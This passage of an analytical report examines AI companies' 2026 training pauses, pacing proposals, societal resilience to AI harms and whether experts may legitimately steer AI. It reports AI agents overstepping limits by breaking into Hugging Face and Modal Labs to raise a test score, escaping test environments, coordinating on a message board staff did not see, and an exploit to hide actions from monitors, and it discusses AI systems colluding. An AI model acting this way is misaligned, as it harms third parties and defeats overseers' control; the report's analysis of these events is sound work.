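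Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also "accelerates the field". Zvi objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He thinks the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still badly inadequate, which makes this a bad tradeoff, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

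In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, meaning how much they mind a rival's success. A careful newcomer therefore has to reduce everyone's enmity to keep the risk from rising. A third team would have to reduce it by a third, and a ninth by 11%. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, so each new company probably increased enmity instead.

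These founders influenced AI and improved how companies test and describe their models. But OpenAI also did more than any other company to start a race that its founders had hoped to make safer, so it didn't change the pace of AI development in the direction they intended.

### A pledge, a letter and an essay

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed the promise, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Weaker safety practices can evidently spread between companies, as stronger ones can.

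In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger manton (2026) quoted this and remarked that a pause would be convenient for a company whose revenue would continue during it.

The following month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had over 1,200 signatories, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By early August, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and named among the signatories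 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran the company Safe Superintelligence.

The letter, whose text appears in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The request was modest and easy to sign, and it committed no employer to anything. Anthropic had already raised the subject in June, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't explain why people wanted such tools, although it may have helped persuade so many to sign.

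In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build more AI, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

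- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

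Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but he also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

### What prompted the pauses

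OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own work at least five times between August and November.

| When | Company | What it held back | What had happened before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Its agents acted without permission on the internet | Several weeks for the training |
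| September | OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model sometimes exceeded its authority in internal tests | Indefinitely |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

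A failure by the company's own systems preceded each of the first four decisions. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links OpenAI's August pause to a model that escaped its test environment. Axios reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, attributes Anthropic's pause to unauthorised actions by its agents. In September, OpenAI's research model had exploited a configuration error, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Any company whose software had just broken into other people's computers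 would have reason to stop and repair it, whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence.

The earlier record also suggests that one summer of accidents affected training schedules more than three years of warnings had. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months, and no major laboratory did. Amodei now says, perhaps correctly, that such a pause would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

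An accident probably caused the pauses, but experts influenced what people thought it meant. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal, so executives could have treated it as an ordinary security failure. But experts had spent years describing how agents might evade control, and organisations that study this danger, such as METR and Redwood Research, were ready to investigate. Their findings added to the alarm. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how people learned that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what was in effect a message board, which staff discovered only after the attack.

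The November delay is the best evidence for persuasion because it followed no particular failure. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. The attack may still have had an indirect effect, since in September Amodei had urged all developers to act as if they had been attacked themselves. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

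### What rivals did in the meantime

None of this stopped companies from releasing new models. In August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and began selling GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days later. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September, ten days after Amodei published his essay about slowing down. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before that pause ended.

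Google seems to have moved fastest since October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Zvi's list of November releases also included new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba.

In January, Anthropic will decide whether to extend its delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the pause covers only the large training run. Smaller research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that its share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's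 trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a short delay.

### Speed limits and thresholds

The November essay also contains a more lasting restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days, with extensions if a qualified agency considers them necessary. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly.

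His reaction is understandable. Researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, a wait of *T* days delays progress by only

*T*(1 − 1/*k*)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, which he considers optimistic. The total delay would be 42 days. With the proposed legal waits, it would be six to nine months, still less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. He does describe the 14 days as only a first small step.

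Altman and Brockman replied to Amodei within hours, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each in a series of thresholds.

OpenAI suggests basing these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. If a model gives the *N* words of a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

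exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of eight. Perplexity is useful as a warning because developers can predict it fairly well before a training run ends. But companies would have to test their models on the same text for their scores to be comparable, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. A threshold based on perplexity would therefore need other tests as well, as OpenAI accepts.

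OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow, and said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei likewise wants legislation because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone. The executives whose influence is in question are therefore making the same points about competition as the sceptics. Critics suspect another motive, and Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that such rules would let the leading companies shut others out. Amodei's proposals exempt smaller companies but could still make it harder for them to catch up.

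### When AI does the research

All of these forms of leverage depend on companies needing people to build AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

To get this number, Anthropic assessed its own work and used its own models to make the ratings. Leading a task under supervision also differs from choosing what to study. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if people did the other 74% at their old speed (1 ÷ 0.74), though people also use Claude in the work they lead themselves. The index is good evidence that Claude's role at Anthropic is growing quickly, but weak evidence of how soon the company could manage without its researchers.

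Automation would weaken employees well before it replaced them all. In the example of the thirty researchers who resign together, the company loses three months, but it would lose only about six weeks if AI agents could take over half of their work at once. Managers could wait out a delay that short, so a strike would be a much weaker threat. People who do the tasks that AI still can't do might gain bargaining power for a while, because the rest of the work depends on them, but there would be fewer of them each year if automation continued.

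Executives would gain the power their employees lost. An executive who wants to skip a safety test today needs many people to go along with it, and any of them might object, resign or talk to a journalist. With enough reliable agents, a handful of people could do the same work, and whistleblower laws achieve little if hardly anyone sees what happens. Altman himself warned in September that power could become concentrated in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that executives might not control their agents either, in which case both they and their employees would lose power.

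Researchers who want conditions on how companies use AI therefore have a reason to demand them soon. Outside evaluators with access to a company could preserve some of the scrutiny that employees now provide, as long as the company can't remove the evaluators at will.

### Whether the builders steered AI in 2026

The letter's effect is the hardest to show. It asked for international tools to control the pace of AI, and by the end of November the US government had agreed only to an incident channel and further talks with China. The attack on Hugging Face could explain both steps. The letter may have made it easier for executives to discuss slowing down in public, but Altman was already talking about it after the breach.

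The pauses improved security inside the companies, as their leaders intended. During its eleven-day pause, OpenAI let agents attack its defences, and they found several ways to escape, which staff then closed. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over a hundred more to follow, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. Such repairs can outlast the pauses, but they may be incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported an exploit in October that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, and they had not verified the company's fixes.

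The pauses did very little to slow AI down. OpenAI's were shorter than the usual gap between companies, and competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic's delay could set its next model back by six weeks or more, but it will slow progress at the frontier only if no rival reaches the same level first.

The commitment to outside evaluators comes closest to a case of a few experts steering AI development. One executive proposed it, his main competitor matched it, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to other companies. Zvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything an employee can see, mainly to protect trade secrets. The commitment is also less than three months old, which is too recent to show whether it will last, and Anthropic withdrew its earlier pledge to pause after almost two and a half years.

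## What adaptation requires from the rest of society

The pauses of 2026 gave everyone outside the AI companies a few extra weeks at most. Hospitals, water companies and schools therefore have to cope with new capabilities about as fast as AI companies release them. Sceptics of expert influence think the outcome depends mainly on how well these institutions cope.

### Where society can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm from AI. Capability-modifying interventions change which capabilities developers create or who can obtain them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or keeping its weights private. Adaptation leaves the technology unchanged and makes the rest of society less vulnerable to it. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer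 world.

They expect capability-modifying interventions to work less well over time, because falling costs let more organisations train dangerous models. They cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had already used more compute than GPT-3 needed. Users can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and weights can leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered them to researchers. Even safeguards that work can block legitimate uses. For example, keeping virology out of a model so that it can't help a terrorist make a pathogen also prevents it from helping medical students with the subject.

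Harm from AI happens in steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier for whoever attempts it, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the consequences if it succeeds.

Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a city's infrastructure. Suppose the target is the electricity network. Governments can discourage the attempt by agreeing to track down and prosecute such groups across borders. If the group tries anyway, the power company can keep it out by fixing flaws in its software before the group can exploit them, possibly with AI's help, and by exchanging warnings with other companies. If the power goes out, generators keep hospitals running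 while engineers follow a restart plan they have practised.

Remedies can be simple. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. This works only if a company has kept its manual controls and some people who know how to use them.

| Who | What they can do about an attack on the electricity network | Point in the chain |
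|---|---|---|
| National government | Help other countries find and prosecute attackers, and watch important networks for intruders | Avoidance |
| Courts | Punish attackers, and decide who pays for the damage | Avoidance and remedy |
| Power company | Repair flaws, and separate office computers from the grid's controls | Defence |
| Employers in its supply chain | Train staff to spot fraudulent emails, and limit who can open sensitive files | Defence |
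| Schools | Teach people to recognise AI-generated scams, and plan for days without power | Defence and remedy |
| Hospitals | Test generators, and keep copies of patient records offline | Remedy |
| Local government | Rehearse the restart, and shelter people who can't stay at home | Remedy |

Courts can only act after an attack, but they help prevent attacks if potential attackers expect punishment. This probably deters criminals who want money more than it deters terrorists, who often have less to lose.

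These institutions also depend on each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work. Owning the right equipment isn't enough either. During the same storm, backup power failed at one of the city's main hospitals, and staff had to evacuate about 300 patients.

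Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to prevent the next one. After an attack on a power company, adaptation is easy to neglect once the power is back. But if the company reports how the attackers got in, other companies can close the same gap.

### The adaptation buffer

Most of these measures take months or years, so their success depends a lot on how much warning people get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls this warning period the adaptation buffer. It starts when a dangerous capability appears at the frontier, or when experts can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability is widely available.

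Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Governments can monitor the few developers at the frontier, but a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, becomes available to more people every year. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

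Nobody has measured how quickly defences against AI spread, so the following example uses an invented rate. Suppose that every three months, a defence reaches half of the systems that still lack it. After *t* months, the share of systems with the defence is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the time needed to protect half of the remaining systems, here three months. About 60% of systems have the defence after four months, the usual lag of open-weight models, and 80% after seven, the upper estimate for cyber tasks.

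| Time to protect half of the remaining systems | Protected after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 year | 21% | 33% | 44% |

Giving defenders access to a new model three months before its release extends a buffer of four months to seven, and one of seven months to ten. If an organisation protects half of its remaining systems every three months, the extra time halves the number left unprotected. It helps much less if the organisation needs a year to protect half of its systems, perhaps because it has to wait for next year's budget.

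Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters in this formula, so doubling the speed of installation helps as much as doubling the buffer. AI companies have a lot of influence over *t* but much less over *h*, which depends on things like a hospital's budget and whether a manager will let technicians switch off a machine to repair it.

Organisations can be slow to adopt a defence even when it is free. The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed the fix. The attack disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services.

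A high average can also hide serious weaknesses. If an attacker can enter a hospital's network through any of ten suppliers, and each has an 80% chance of being protected, there is only an 11% chance that all ten are. Raising each supplier's chance to 90% increases this to 35%.

Toner suggests that developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited time, and that researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. In 2025 she thought forecasts of AI that could help novices make known pathogens were already clear enough to act on, because OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of this. In her view, work on biological defences should therefore have started before anyone had proof that a model could give such help. She suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing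 vaccines that work against many strains.

### Harms that leave no time to prepare

The buffer depends on attackers getting a capability later than defenders do. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so their victims had no buffer. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking.

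Other defences exist but take too long. A power company can restore its software from a backup in days, but it may wait two years or more to replace a large transformer destroyed in an attack. A new pathogen could spread around the world before anyone produces enough vaccine. Some harms, such as the spread of a fake sexual image, cannot be undone for the victim, even if a court later awards compensation.

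If AI reduces demand for an occupation over several years, governments have time to spot the trend, pay unemployment insurance and fund retraining, and employers have time to train staff for other work. But Toner doubts that society could cope if an economic upheaval, several new threats and a loss of control over AI all arrived within a few years.

She is also much less hopeful about adaptation to AI systems that people can't control, because societies have long experience of people misusing tools but none of tools that are smarter than people. Bernardi and colleagues do propose some measures against a gradual loss of control. One remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. This could work for a company run badly by AI, but it is a poor remedy for a full loss of control, because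 by then the agencies might depend on the same systems.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Toner would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities so that people can prepare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less trust in delay. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments should concentrate on resilience and reject nonproliferation. Nonproliferation here means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models.

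Their practical objection to nonproliferation is that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and that enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. They also think nonproliferation makes failures worse. A country whose safety depends on keeping a model secret loses that safety with one leak. If everyone uses the same few models, one flaw exposes everyone, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers have the access needed to study how to make the models safe.

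Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. Three should help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up knowledge and technical expertise, especially in government
- specific measures such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining group of measures includes releasing open-weight models and having several regulators instead of one. They admit these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but would still pursue them cautiously while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But nobody can recall published weights, so changing course on open-weight releases would only affect later models.

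*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. The essay gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it responds to harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, perhaps through an emergency order. The more of these signs an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be.

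By this standard, voluntary tests before release are fairly ordinary and export controls on chips are modest. Requiring the government's approval for every new model would be extraordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that milder measures would lead to such a requirement, because each would fail to stop the spread of AI, and its failure would create pressure for a stricter one. They compare this to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

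They also point out that programs that search for software flaws have been free for years and already work on a scale that no person can match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But turning a flaw into an attack still took human skill, and AI agents can increasingly do that too. The earlier transition wasn't painless either, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

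The short lag of open-weight models supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation, but it also makes resilience harder. In the example with the three-month rate, 40% of systems are still unprotected after four months. An extra month would reduce this to 31%, so even a short delay helps if people use it to install defences. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. They also call early-access schemes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often can't defend themselves.

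They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, which the American federal government is bad at organising. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier. The difficulty of building resilience is a serious problem for their position, because a policy that requires better government may take longer to work than the buffer lasts.

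### If AI spreads quickly or becomes superintelligent

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, partly because institutions adopt it cautiously where mistakes are serious. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to adopt AI. It also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average user. Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of its research suggest that AI companies have since used AI heavily in their own work.

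Defences may spread more slowly than individuals adopt AI. A doctor can open a chatbot in a minute, but replacing a hospital's old network requires money, contractors and a time when the wards can manage without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to approve a new tool. If AI spreads as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects, the dangers could arrive well before the defences.

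The more fundamental disagreement is about whether society could defend itself against a hostile superintelligence. Strong passwords and spam filters work against ordinary criminals but are little use against a determined intelligence agency. Members of the AI Futures Project think a hostile superintelligence would be more like the intelligence agency. In their view, the only good protection would be to build AI without hostile goals, which is a task for its developers.

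Using AI for defence wouldn't solve this problem either. If the attacker's and defender's AI systems both have goals that conflict with people's, they might cooperate with each other. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese systems do this by making a deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already called this danger speculative. They expect companies to test AI in less important roles before trusting it with serious decisions, and they treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that researchers can work on. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to be less confident, because OpenAI's agents got out during a test. But OpenAI contained the agents, and the attack doesn't show that a future system could defeat every defence.

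If the AI Futures Project is right, preparation by the rest of society can reduce the damage from weaker systems, but survival depends on whether a small group of developers solves alignment. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, far more depends on ordinary institutions. Both sides support incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, among other measures, so governments can act on these without settling the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's members call Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps 75% allies. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but argues that their policies may be right, because it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up.

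The two sides still differ on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor see the models' wide availability as a source of resilience. Members of the AI Futures Project doubt that wide availability would help governments respond to an attack. They ask whether a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

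### Measuring how prepared society is

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote of preparedness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track." There is little evidence to test this claim. Bengio and colleagues judged in 2026 that efforts to build resilience were uneven and largely untested. Most of the measures they list come from experience with other dangers, and few researchers have checked how well the measures work against AI.

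In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose assessing how exposed a country is to harm, how well it could respond immediately to a shock, and what it is doing to reduce the risk over the longer term. For cyberattacks, they suggest measuring how much the country relies on digital services, how quickly organisations install security updates, and whether it is training enough specialists. For biological attacks, the indicators include the population's health, stocks of medicines and the screening of orders for genetic material.

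They tried the framework on Australia, using public data, and found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and government agencies' cybersecurity. They didn't attempt an overall score in this first trial. They also found it hard to judge whether Australia was prepared well enough, because they had no defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries. Recent data was often hard to find, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They left out loss of control because they thought researchers hadn't yet defined it well enough to assess a country's readiness for it.

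Some of the indicators are indirect. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of people on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as a rough guide to the number of cybersecurity professionals, although many users have no security training. For biological risks, they found the Global Health Security Index useful. In 2019 that index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, yet both had more Covid deaths per person than many other rich countries. A country can have good laboratories and plans but still respond late.

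In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt an agent quickly and whether it reports incidents publicly, and looked for evidence in 21 Microsoft documents. The documents were strong on security products, tests of what agents can do, and controls on each agent's permissions. They were weaker on limits the company would never cross, duties to shut agents down, help for people harmed by agents, and public incident reports.

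Simons and colleagues noticed that coverage was best where resilience also helped Microsoft sell its products, and worst where a promise might conflict with its commercial interests. Other companies have similar incentives, but one company is too small a sample to establish a pattern. The method also measures only what a company publishes, not whether it follows its own rules. A company with good safeguards and few public documents could look worse than one with poor safeguards and many public documents.

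Spending is easier to count, and it looks small. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total for research on protecting society, while Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation pledged much more, $25 billion, but that also covers other causes, so only part of it will pay for resilience. By comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data centre project total $500 billion over four years. These figures from Bengio and colleagues leave out most ordinary spending on hospitals, policing and cybersecurity, which may do more for resilience than any AI-specific fund.

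### What experts contribute and what they cannot do

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They consider a society resilient if it can keep going through this cycle.

Experts contribute most by identifying risks. Developers and outside testers can discover what a model makes possible before other people encounter it, but their warnings have to be specific. A water company can act on a list of the pumps and controllers whose software has known flaws, but it can do little with a warning that a model is good at hacking. Developers can also release a model in stages, so that problems show up while few people have access.

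Experts can help society respond by writing standards and building tools. A small utility that can't evaluate every claim about AI security can still follow a good checklist. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. The American defence research agency DARPA is funding a project to translate old software into a programming language that prevents a common kind of error. Thousands of organisations may use the same program, so one team's repair can protect all of them once they install it.

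This is a way for a small group to have a large effect through adaptation, but a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Bengio and colleagues also report a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Experts therefore have to decide both how to build such a tool and who gets it first.

Carrying out a response depends mostly on other people, who have the local knowledge that Hayek described. Only public authorities can pass laws, raise taxes or decide which district gets electricity first after a blackout, and people are more likely to accept these decisions if they had a say in them.

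Knowing the right response doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The people who need to act may not know about the right response, may lack the money or staff, or may need other countries to cooperate.

Companies may also lack a financial incentive to adopt protections that would benefit society. Suppose that protecting a water company's computers would cost $2 million and prevent expected losses of $5 million, but $4 million of those losses would fall on its customers. The company would save only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to pay, even though society would gain a net $3 million. A government can change this by requiring the protection, subsidising it or making the company liable for its customers' losses. Experts who recommend these measures still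 need a government to impose them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for companies, governments and others to work on resilience at the same time, though it acknowledges that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. It treats responding to the hacking abilities of recent models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, as urgent practice for dealing with stronger ones. A hospital that learns this year to install security fixes within weeks can use the same staff and procedures when the next model finds different flaws.

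## Whether experts are entitled to steer

Even if a small group of experts can steer AI, they may have no right to do it on everyone else's behalf. For example, the hospitals and water companies that have to prepare for new AI systems mostly had no part in the decision to build them.

### The argument from competence

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors convict someone of murder because they ignored the evidence or disliked the defendant, most people would agree that nobody should carry out the sentence. Governments also force their decisions on people who can't opt out, and those decisions can take away someone's liberty or life. Brennan argues that people therefore have a right to competent decisions from an electorate as well as from a jury. He thinks many voters know too little to decide competently, and he would accept epistocracy,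 or rule by the knowledgeable, if it worked better than democracy. One version gives extra votes to people who pass a test. In another, everyone votes as they do now, and a council of knowledgeable people can veto laws but not make them.

A similar veto for AI could let a council of researchers block a model's release. Some evidence also supports Brennan's low opinion of what the public knows. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy to choose among three descriptions of how large language models work. Even with a reward for correct answers, only 24% chose the right one, that the models use prediction techniques, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

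But people don't need to know this to decide whether they want a chatbot teaching their children, or how much danger they would accept in return for better medicines. These are largely questions about values, and a degree in computer science doesn't help much in answering them.

### Why knowledge may not confer authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that her patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't give her the right to search his house for cigarettes.

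Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so a group can't justify its power by claiming to be wise, even if it is. A test of knowledge could also select people who share a bias that nobody has noticed. Estlund still thinks knowledge matters, and he defends democracy partly because he expects it to make better decisions than tossing a coin would.

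Brennan replies that he claimed only that incompetence takes away a right to rule, not that competence gives anyone one. Similarly, failing a driving test bars someone from driving but doesn't entitle anyone else to drive them around. Brennan is writing about governments, but if his argument also covers companies, it counts against AI developers as much as against voters. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that the field aims to build AI far smarter than people and that "we don't know how to do that safely". If Scher is right, the developers are exposing other people to deadly risks they don't know how to manage.

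### When only a few people see the danger

If a few researchers correctly concluded that the next generation of models would cause a disaster, and the public didn't believe them, Estlund's objection would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the experts being wrong. But much of what the researchers could do requires no authority over anyone. They can resign, publish their evidence or ask a legislature for a ban, and a company that believes them can hold back its own model. Secretly sabotaging a rival's data centre or faking test results to frighten a minister is different because it takes the decision away from everyone else.

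The researchers might answer that the stakes justify it. Say that overriding the public prevents a loss of *L* if they are right and causes a loss of *C* if they are wrong. On average, overriding the public is worthwhile if the probability that they are right is above

*C*/(*C* + *L*)

If the disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless intervention, a 1% chance of being right is enough to justify intervening. But many groups could meet that standard. TVW also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. His supporters could claim at least a 1% chance of being right and override the public to keep AI open, while Scher's colleagues could override it to shut AI down. High stakes alone therefore can't entitle anyone to act, and other people need some way to check the claim first.

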